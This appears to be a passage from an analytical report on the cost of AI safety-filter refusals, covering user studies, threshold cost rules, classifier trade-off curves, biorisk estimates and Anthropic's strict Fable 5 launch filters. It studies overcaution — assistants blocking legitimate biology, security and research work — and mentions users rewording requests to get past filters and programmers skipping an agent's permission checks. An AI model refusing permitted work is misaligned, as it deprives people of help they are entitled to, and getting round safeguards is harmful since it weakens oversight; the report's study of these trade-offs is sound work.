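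*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined all kinds of friction, including misunderstandings and factual errors, across 250,000 conversations. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. When they reworded a request, the outcome was unproductive in 19.8% of cases. Rewording may work less well against a filter, which can react to the subject of a request however the user phrases it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop.

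### Separating tone, explanation and help

Styles such as "direct refusal" and "redirection" differ in several ways at once. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* offers a finer classification. It first records whether the reply delivers all, part or none of the requested output. If the reply delivers none, the classification records whether the reason given is the model's inability, the company's policy or the ethics of the request. A refusal with no reason is "bare". The classification also covers features such as apologies, sympathy, criticism of the request and alternatives, and it distinguishes offering an alternative from providing one.

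The paper applied this classification to 16 models' replies to 200 harmful prompts. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason; 55% offered an alternative, but 39% actually provided one. More than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 included an apology, but by early 2026 only 0–4% did. The paper did not test how users reacted to these features of refusals.

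The most important distinction when measuring usefulness is between offering help and providing it. An apology may make someone feel better, but it doesn't answer the question. An explanation can be useful if it tells the person what to change, or that rewording is pointless and they should look elsewhere. An alternative is useful only if it serves the same purpose. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, explained refusals scored higher for transparency and redirections scored higher for helpfulness, but satisfaction was almost the same, so measuring satisfaction alone would have missed these differences.

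Explanations also seem to help less when users are refused more often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the US answers to 18 questions. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, which were due to missing or conflicting information, not safety. Stating this reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 among participants who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. If safety refusals work the same way, explanations will do little to satisfy a biologist whom a filter stops several times a day.

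### When dislike is a poor guide to cost

A refusal has a usefulness cost only if the request was legitimate, but people with harmful aims dislike refusals too. Zheng and colleagues conclude that participants in malicious roles reacted even more negatively than those in harmless ones. Their analysis can't establish this. It includes a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, and in their design the motive and the type of reply already determine that term completely. The published coefficients still give a valid average for each group, and these averages point the other way:

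| Style of reply | Fall in satisfaction, harmless motive | Fall in satisfaction, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 3.94 | 2.95 |
| Explained refusal | 3.16 | 2.21 |
| Redirection | 3.01 | 2.47 |
| Partial compliance | 1.56 | 1.25 |

When refused, volunteers told to imagine a malicious motive lost 70–82% as much satisfaction as those told to imagine a harmless one. Each loss is measured against a full answer given to someone with the same motive. If a survey covered equal numbers of both groups after direct refusals, about 43% of the measured loss would come from people the filter was right to stop, and so would not count as usefulness cost. Real attackers might react differently from these volunteers, but there is no reason to expect them to welcome a refusal.

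The votes and conversation logs also mix legitimate requests with harmful ones. Kireyev studied only prompts with a noticeable moderation score, so some of the people who left had asked for something harmful. To estimate the usefulness cost from such data, a researcher would have to recalculate the effect for legitimate requests alone.

People can also be satisfied with a false answer, even though acting on it may leave them far worse off than getting no answer. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, yet they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. On average, people who saw nine true and nine false answers were slightly more satisfied (3.38 out of 5) than people who saw eight of each and two refusals with explanations (3.21).

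The vague replies in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues carry a similar risk. Participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, scoring vague replies only 1.34 points below full answers and direct refusals 4.18 points below. But they didn't have to use the replies to light a fire. A camper who relied on a vague reply might discover its gaps only in the woods, whereas after a direct refusal they would have known to look elsewhere. This kind of partial compliance is close to the silent degradation that researchers objected to in Fable 5, and it may be popular partly because it is hard to notice.

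Satisfaction ratings can exaggerate how much usefulness is lost to a refusal. A blunt refusal may infuriate a programmer who then rewords the question and gets the answer ten seconds later. Satisfaction describes how the refusal felt, which matters to a company that wants to keep its customers, but it has to be measured separately from whether people finished what they set out to do.

### Putting a value on one refusal

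In the formula $C = fL + k$, $L$ is the average loss from a wrongly blocked request. Researchers could estimate it from which models people choose, how much time they lose to a refusal, or how much they would pay to avoid one.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model how refusals affect each model's market share. They found that stricter moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. Of these studies, this one comes closest to estimating an economic value, but a change in market share is not a loss per refusal. Votes also show which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so a refusal that lost to an answer that saved the voter a day's work looks the same as one that lost to a mildly amusing answer.

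Time would be a more direct measure. Suppose a study follows people whose legitimate requests a filter has refused:

| What the person does | Share of people | Minutes lost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request and gets an answer | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Finds the answer elsewhere | 25% | 15 | 3.75 |
| Gives up on an answer that would have saved 30 minutes | 15% | 30 | 4.5 |
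| **Average loss** | | | **9.45** |

In this invented example, the people who give up account for almost half the lost time. If a clearer explanation led 10% of people to reword the request instead of giving up, the average loss would fall from 9.45 to 6.65 minutes, even if everyone disliked the refusal just as much.

None of these studies timed people in this way. Kireyev's data show how often people try again, but not how long it took them or whether those who left found an answer elsewhere. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a second request recovers the answer by having a language model play a user who asks again and makes a harmless purpose more obvious. However, the simulated user has no deadline and doesn't get tired of asking, so an experiment would still need real people doing real tasks.

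The studies did not measure willingness to pay either. A researcher could offer people a choice between subscriptions that differ in price and in how often the assistant refuses. In a standard statistical model of such choices, the value of avoiding one refusal is

$$\text{willingness to pay} = \frac{\text{effect of one more refusal on the choice}}{\text{effect of one more dollar on the choice}}$$

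If one extra refusal a week put people off as much as a $2 increase in the monthly price, each refusal would be as bad for them as paying about 46 cents more. Calculating this figure requires measuring how much refusals put people off and how much price increases do. Chatbot Arena votes can provide something like the first measurement but not the second, because the voters don't pay for the answers.

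The average price people would pay to avoid refusals would hide large losses to small groups such as security engineers, just as an average refusal rate does. Attackers would pay too, so the researcher would have to exclude them before counting the result as usefulness cost. People also can't put a sensible price on losses they never notice, such as a deliberately vague answer they mistook for a complete one.

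## Trade-off curves and the choice of a threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. The best setting depends on how common harmful requests are, how much damage a missed one does, and how much blocking a legitimate one harms the user.

### From scores to a curve

Most classifiers give each request a score, for example from 0 to 1, and flag the request if its score reaches the threshold. Each threshold therefore has its own detection rate and false positive rate, and this pair is called an operating point. An invented filter, run on a million requests of which 100 are harmful, might have these operating points:

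| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | about 100 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 1% | 99 | about 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 10% | 100 | about 100,000 |

Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A filter that stops nothing is at the bottom left of the graph, one that stops everything is at the top right, and a perfect one is at the top left. Filters that flag requests at random lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Youden's J is a point's height above that diagonal.

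In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett recommend trade-off curves because they separate a classifier's skill from the base rate and from how much each kind of error matters. Overall accuracy does not separate them, so a filter that stops nothing is 99.9% accurate if harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

The curve is hard to read on ordinary axes when harmful requests are rare. The thresholds from 0.9 to 0.4 all fall within the leftmost hundredth of the graph, so engineers often stretch the axes, for example with a logarithmic scale.

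### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. Suppose a developer can choose between four filters, each with a fixed threshold, for the same million requests:

| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | about 1,000 |
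| B | 84% | 0.4% | 16 | about 4,000 |
| C | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | about 5,000 |
| D | 93% | 0.6% | 7 | about 6,000 |

C dominates D because it blocks more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones. If the two filters cost the same to run and a block does equal damage under either, there is no reason to choose D. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three form the Pareto frontier.

The frontier combines the best points from every available filter's curve, so it may follow one filter's curve at low false positive rates and another's at high ones. Changing a filter's threshold moves it along its own curve, which reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A developer whose filter lies behind the frontier can reduce both error rates by replacing the filter, but may not be able to do so by changing its threshold.

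B is on the frontier, but it is never the best choice, however the developer weighs false positives against missed harmful requests. If the developer sent a random quarter of requests to A and the rest to C, the combination would have the same false positive rate as B, 0.4%, but detect 91% of harmful requests instead of 84%. Provost and Fawcett therefore draw the convex hull, the tightest boundary around all the points that never bends inward, and keep only the filters on it. Few developers would assign filters at random, since someone could resend a harmful request until it reached the weaker one. But the hull still identifies which filters could be best for some weighting of the two errors.

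Published comparisons often give only one point on each filter's trade-off curve. *TRACE* (2026) measured the two error rates of 18 guard models, which are classifiers built to screen prompts and answers. Some, including the ShieldGemma models, wrongly flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B was among the most balanced, missing 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagging 9.11% of safe ones. That balance would suit few public assistants. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, the filter would stop about 90 of them, along with about 91,000 legitimate requests. A higher threshold might work better, but a single point doesn't show how the filter would perform at other thresholds.

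### The cost rule

To choose between points on the frontier, let $\pi$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Let $M$ be the cost of missing a harmful request and $L$ the average loss from a wrongful block. The expected cost per request is:

$$\text{expected cost} = \pi(1-d)M + (1-\pi)fL$$

Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by $\Delta d$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta f$. It pays if the harm avoided is greater than the usefulness lost:

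$$\pi\,\Delta d\,M > (1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{M}{L} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\Delta d}$$

Lowering the invented filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 raises detection from 95% to 99% and false positives from 0.1% to 1%. This blocks 4 more harmful requests and about 9,000 more legitimate ones, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than about 2,250 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

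| Change in threshold | Extra harmful requests stopped | Extra legitimate requests stopped | Wrongful blocks per extra harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to 0.9 | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 15 | 900 | 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 4 | 9,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.7 if a missed harm is 500 times as bad as a wrongful block, and 0.4 if it is 10,000 times as bad.

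An average can hide how many wrongful blocks it takes to stop the last few harmful requests. At a threshold of 0.4, the filter stops about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Someone who thinks a missed harm is 500 times as bad as a wrongful block might accept that ratio, although stopping each of the last four harmful requests takes 2,250 wrongful blocks.

The choice of threshold depends as much on the base rate of harmful requests as on how bad each kind of error is. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same change in threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 would block 400 more harmful requests and about 8,900 more legitimate ones. The change would then be worthwhile even if a missed harm were only 22 times as bad as a wrongful block.

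$M$ should include only harm that the filter would prevent. If the sender could easily get the same answer from another model or a textbook, blocking the request prevents little harm, however serious the subject.

### Thresholds as probabilities

The same rule applies to a single request. If the probability that it is harmful is $p$, stopping it pays when:

$$pM > (1-p)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{L+M}$$

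At a cost ratio of 2,250, the filter should stop any request with more than a 0.044% chance of being harmful, even though almost every such request is legitimate. Doctors make the same calculation at less extreme ratios. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

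This rule requires calibrated scores, which means, for example, that a tenth of the requests that score 0.1 are harmful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the user of a calibrated classifier knows how to move the threshold when the base rate or the cost ratio changes.

Suppose a developer calibrated a filter on a test set in which half the requests were harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. In traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful (odds of 1 to 9,999), the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. The filter should still block this request if allowing a harmful request is 2,250 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, but not if it is 1,000 times as bad.

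*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* warns that a classifier tuned for one threshold may be highly unreliable at other scores. Checking these other scores is difficult when harm is rare, because a reviewer would have to read thousands of requests with scores near 0.044% to find one harmful example.

### Choosing without an agreed cost ratio

If people disagree about the cost ratio, an analyst can compare filters over a range of ratios. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* does this with a measure called net benefit:

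$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $p_t$ is the probability at which someone would act. For a filter, the last fraction equals $L/M$. The table gives the net benefit for the invented filter, in harms stopped per million requests after subtracting the loss from wrongful blocks.

| Cost of a missed harm, in wrongful blocks | 95% detection, 0.1% false positives | 99% detection, 1% false positives | Stop every request |
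|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94.0 | 89.0 | −900 |
| 2,250 | 94.6 | 94.6 | −344 |
| 10,000 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 0 |

The two thresholds differ by at most five harms per million across this range. A team that disagrees about the ratio might therefore gain more from improving the filter than from arguing about its threshold.

Developers can also set a limit on one error and minimise the other. Provost and Fawcett describe the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which selects the threshold with the highest detection rate that doesn't exceed a maximum false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues took this approach with their chemistry classifiers. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most attack attempts within three limits. The classifiers could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat,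 a public collection of chats, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench. The total false positive rate on single-question chats from WildChat could be at most 5%.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) instead limits the false omission rate, the share of allowed requests that are harmful. This limit has to account for the base rate. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, an assistant with no filter has a false omission rate of 0.01%, so it would meet a limit of 1%.

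Setting a limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a missed harm is than a wrongful block. A developer who picks the invented filter's 1% false positive rate over the other points in the table acts as if a missed harm is between 2,250 and 90,000 times as bad. Stating that range would let other people dispute it.

### Rare catastrophic harms

For filters against biological weapons, nobody knows what share of requests would contribute to an attack or what missing one would cost. The cost rule needs only the product of the two. If $H$ is the total harm that an unfiltered assistant would enable in a year and $N$ is the number of legitimate requests, a stricter threshold pays if:

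$$\Delta d\,H > N\,\Delta f\,L$$

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates something close to $H$ for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. If future AI systems gave such people substantial help with laboratory work and planning, and nobody added further safeguards, the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. The 90% range for total deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similarly wide ranges.

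Suppose the world's assistants receive a trillion legitimate requests a year, and a stricter threshold again adds 4 percentage points of detection and 0.9 points of false positives. The stricter threshold would wrongly block 9 billion more requests a year. Suppose also that it prevents 4% of the added harm. The table scales the $100 billion up and down in proportion to Righetti's range for deaths.

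| Harm added by AI each year | Harm the stricter threshold prevents | Highest loss per wrongful block at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| $8.6 billion | $0.34 billion | 4 cents |
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 44 cents |
| $2.2 trillion | $87 billion | $9.70 |

In the earlier invented example, a refusal wasted 9.45 minutes on average, worth about $4.70 at $30 an hour. At that cost per wrongful block, the stricter threshold is worth using only if the true value is near the top of Righetti's range. If the developer could get the same protection with a hundredth as many wrongful blocks, for instance by applying the stricter threshold only to biology, it would be worth using at a cost of up to $44 per block on the central estimate and about $3.80 on the lowest. Better targeting therefore also makes the decision depend less on where the true value falls in Righetti's range, which nobody knows.

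Other forecasts are also uncertain. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also found a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their 77 forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

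The forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those with access to mid-2025 language models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecast fell to 0.2%, and the forecasters disagreed less. The trial does not show how much today's stronger models would help. The forecasts also include laboratory accidents and attacks planned without AI, which no filter on an assistant would prevent.

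The missing numbers are also hard to obtain by testing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a test that finds no harmful answers should shift one's beliefs about a model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model has the higher rate fall by only 23%. By Kaur's formula, cutting those odds tenfold takes about 4,600 clean prompts, or about 460,000 if both rates are a hundred times lower. Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones need far fewer trials. If a test flags an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold.

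It is also hard to assign the harm of a catastrophe to one request, because an attacker would need many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a 50-step scientific process in which an attacker could get full details past the filter for 60% of the steps and partial details for the rest. The chance of completing the process still fell about 100,000-fold. They stress that the model is only illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and does not let the attacker recover from mistakes. If real attacks work at all like this, a filter can prevent most of the harm without stopping every harmful request, and the last few percentage points of detection are worth less than the cost rule implies.

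A developer who assumes the worst can otherwise justify almost any threshold. For example, under the rule, the hypothetical filter should block a tenth of legitimate requests once the cost ratio passes 90,000.

### Evidence that the frontier can move

Changing the threshold can't improve both error rates along a normal curve, but using a better filter can. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when a filter's decisions don't affect later requests, the information available to the filter determines the best possible curve, and no combination of filters using the same information can beat it. Richer information can improve the curve, though not necessarily at the operating point a developer cares about. For example, an exchange classifier, which reads an answer together with the prompt, has more information than a classifier that reads the answer alone.

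Most classifiers are probably not at this limit, so developers can also make better use of the information they have. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and compared their detection rates at fixed caps on false positives. Classifiers that were larger or had more training data generally detected more.

They also compared their trained classifiers with three they made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained classifiers stopped the most attack attempts, added the fewest refusals and needed the least extra computation.

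#### A two-stage design at a fixed refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their older system and their exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In their two-stage design, a small classifier screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a larger one, which they set to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. Hired testers then looked for serious weaknesses.

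| System | Computation, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage design | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The two-stage design used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, and testers found weaknesses at almost the same rate. But Cunningham and colleagues had also updated the underlying models and made the software more efficient. The new second-stage classifier alone used a third as much computation as the old exchange classifier, so adding the first stage reduced computation by a further factor of only about 1.8.

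The evidence for reduced computation is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers found only one weakness in the final system, when they would have found about four at the older system's rate, and that difference could be luck. The researchers also changed the testers' questions and payments between some of the tests.

A fixed refusal rate on ordinary chats can hide losses for particular users. The final system's first stage is a linear probe, a check on the assistant's internal calculations that takes very little compute. In one comparison, a probe and a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe resisted stored attack attempts almost as well as the classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

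Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. When only the exchanges the probe flagged got a second check, the combination resisted more attacks than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same stored examples they tested on, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new examples.

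#### OpenAI's safe-completion training

A developer can also reduce the loss by training the model to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals. OpenAI's safe-completion training does this by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the partial answer.

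Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two matched models, and compared GPT-5 with the older, refusal-trained o3. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
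| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In both comparisons, the model with safe-completion training did better on both measures. The matched pair is better evidence for the training method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

These results are weaker evidence about usefulness cost because the 2,000 prompts included malicious ones. A separate automatic evaluation of about 9,000 prompts split the results by intent. In the matched pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on the four-point scale, largely because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. On benign and dual-use prompts, the gains were significant but small. On 620 biology prompts, a mix of dangerous requests and harmless ones that looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

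Safe-completion training may also reduce $M$, the average cost of a miss. On the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The matched model with safe-completion training gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

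*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a narrower approach. It leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If this works, the false positive rate stays the same, but wrongly refused users get more useful responses.

### How plots mislead

The two axes of a trade-off plot can show results from unrelated test sets. In the automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, the classifiers raised the share of blocked attack attempts from 14% to 95%, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. At those rates, in a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, the classifiers would stop 81 more harms and add about 3,800 refusals, or 47 per harm stopped. But the tests used attack attempts built to be difficult. If the assistant alone already refused 90 of the 100 harmful requests in real traffic, the classifiers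 could stop at most 10 more, with at least 380 extra refusals for each.

Measuring lost usefulness by how often a filter intervenes can rank filters in the wrong order. Suppose one filter refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests outright, and another sends 0.3% to a weaker model whose answers keep 80% of the value. The second filter would look worse on a plot of intervention rates because it intervenes three times as often, but it removes only 0.06% of total value, compared with 0.1% for the first.

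Small test sets make differences look more certain than they are. If one filter stops 95 of 100 harmful prompts and another stops 99, the 95% uncertainty ranges are roughly 89–98% and 95–100%. The four-point gain that decides the main example could be due to chance. Measuring false positive rates requires even larger test sets. A filter with a true rate of 0.1% would flag one in 1,000 harmless prompts on average, but might easily flag none or three. Without error bars, a reader could mistake such differences for a shift in the frontier.

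Partial compliance is hard to place on a plot that counts every response as either a refusal or an answer. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It refuses 60 of the harmful prompts and partially answers 30. It refuses 5 of the harmless prompts and partially answers 25. It answers the rest in full.

| How the plot treats partial answers | Detection rate | False positive rate |
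|---|---|---|
| As refusals | 90% | 30% |
| As full answers | 60% | 5% |
| As successes on both sets | 90% | 5% |

The last row follows the logic of FalseReject's useful safety rate and dominates the other two, although all three rows describe the same model and the same answers. That row is reasonable only if the partial answers were both safe and useful, which someone would have to check by reading them.

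Finally, a curve measured on separate requests may not describe what happens when people or agents react to a block. Ray shows that when blocking changes what an agent does next, records from an unfiltered agent may not be enough to determine the true trade-off. Suppose each of 100 malicious users tries up to three times, and the filter judges each attempt independently. A filter that stops 95% of attempts would block every attempt by 86 of these users, and one that stops 99% would do so for 97. The stricter threshold would then stop 11 more users, compared with 4 more if each user tried only once. If legitimate users sent the same requests as before, the break-even ratio would fall from 2,250 to about 800.

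## What over-caution leads users and deployers to do

People change their behaviour when a filter keeps blocking their requests. A programmer may reword a request, take it to another company's model or switch off a check that might have prevented an accident. The company that runs the filter loosens it when customers complain and tightens it when a government complains.

### Older evidence on false alarms

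Psychologists studied alarms in cockpits, factories and cars long before AI assistants had safety filters. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the word "disuse" for ignoring or switching off automation that could have helped, and named false alarms as a common cause. When danger is rare, most alerts from even an accurate alarm are false, like most flags in the first section's example. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported in 2007 that people who got many false alarms responded less to the alarm and also relied on it less when it was silent.

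Drivers do something similar. In the 2010s the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn about or correct lane drift were on in only about half of the cars that had them, while systems to prevent front-end collisions were on in more than nine in ten. This is probably because a lane system can react whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling, whereas emergency braking rarely activates.

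Oh and colleagues designed their smooth racing filter partly because they expected abrupt, unexplained overrides to reduce drivers' trust. But they assigned each driver a filter, so their study could not show which drivers would have turned it off.

This evidence applies only loosely to AI assistants. A driver can turn off lane-keeping and still use the car, but someone using a hosted chatbot usually can't turn off its classifiers, so disuse means no longer using the assistant for some subjects, or at all. Coding agents are more like cars, because programmers can run Claude Code in a mode that skips its permission checks, and frequent wrong blocks give them a reason to do so.

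### What users of AI assistants do

Repeating or rewording the request is the best-measured response to over-caution. In the chat logs Kireyev studied, it was also the most common response among people who stayed in the conversation. Anthropic tells Fable users that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps.

A commenter on the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported that the cybersecurity filter had blocked a request for help with a system for classifying bugs. The filter passed the request to Opus, which did not recognise the method. When the commenter explained this in a new chat, Fable helped build the system and then found bugs in a 200,000-line project. The commenter lost little time but called the block "very jarring" and somewhat offensive. However, retrying may also get attackers past the filter.

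Some users can't easily reword a blocked request. *It blocked us at 'hello'* mentions a complaint from someone who wanted to edit the résumé of an application security architect, a job that is hard to describe without mentioning security. It also quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who found that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. Such complaints don't show how common these failures are.

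In Anthropic's apps, users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model, but not the filter itself. With the switch off, a block pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to the weaker model. This suits people who would rather spend a minute rewording than get a worse answer.

A filter can also drive away people it would never have flagged. When Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on AI-development work, the essayist asked friends who did AI safety research whether their projects would be affected. Almost none could tell, and they became very hesitant to use the model. If such researchers account for 1% of a model's work and take a tenth of it elsewhere, the model would lose 0.1% of its work, more than three times the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect.

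There is little data on the other responses. Votes comparing chatbots suggest that strict moderation helps less restricted competitors, but they don't measure cancelled subscriptions. Nobody has published how many customers left an assistant because of its filters, how many applied for verified access, or how many programmers turned off an agent's checks after too many wrong blocks. For now, these responses are inferred from complaints and from older research on other machines.

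### A model of the deployer's choice

The expected-cost rule in the previous section weighs harm and lost usefulness for everyone. A company bears only part of each. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the harm from missed requests that falls on the company, through lawsuits, lost trust or government action. Let $\beta$ be the share of the value lost to wrongful blocks that falls on it, mainly through lost sales. The company gains from a stricter threshold if:

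$$\alpha\,\pi\,\Delta d\,M > \beta\,(1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{M}{L} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{\pi\,\Delta d}$$

It therefore behaves as if the true ratio $M/L$ were multiplied by $\alpha/\beta$. If the two shares are equal, it chooses the threshold that society would want, even if both shares are tiny. It will tend to be too strict if it bears a larger share of the harm than of the lost value, and too loose if it bears a smaller share.

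If a missed harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the best of the four thresholds for the invented filter in the previous section is 0.7. The last column shows how much worse off society is, per million requests, if the company chooses another threshold.

| Company's share of missed harm | Company's share of blocked value | Cost ratio it acts on | Threshold it chooses | Loss to society, in wrongful blocks |
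|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 3,000 | 0.4 (too strict) | 5,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 50 | 0.9 (too loose) | 14,100 |

Several things lower $\alpha$. Victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular assistant, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $200 billion contributed to a catastrophe that cost $2 trillion, it could bear at most a tenth of the harm. But a government that punishes a company heavily for a minor incident can raise $\alpha$ above 1.

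The value of $\beta$ depends on how easily users can notice a loss and switch to a competitor, so it is low if no competitor has a comparable model. If customers pay a flat monthly fee, a refusal even saves the company the cost of computing an answer, as long as the customer stays.

No company has published the figures needed to calculate either share, so we can use the history of Fable 5 to test only whether the model predicts the right direction.

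### Launching with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It blocked more when it launched Fable 5 because, it said, it was worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable's class, with no training for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

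Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and said it had prioritized a fast, safe release over precision. The retrained biology classifier arrived less than nine weeks after launch, which supports the company's claim that waiting for a better one would have taken weeks or months.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly the strictest on any frontier model. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though it soon stopped doing so. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman reported.

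Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. *Claude accelerates protein design* later reported further results from Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models, while the company's most capable model still blocked such work for outsiders. These results suggest that outside protein designers could lose a great deal with each blocked request, a loss Anthropic's own designers did not face.

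If the filter kept the added risk low, the company's interest and society's both favoured launching early over waiting.

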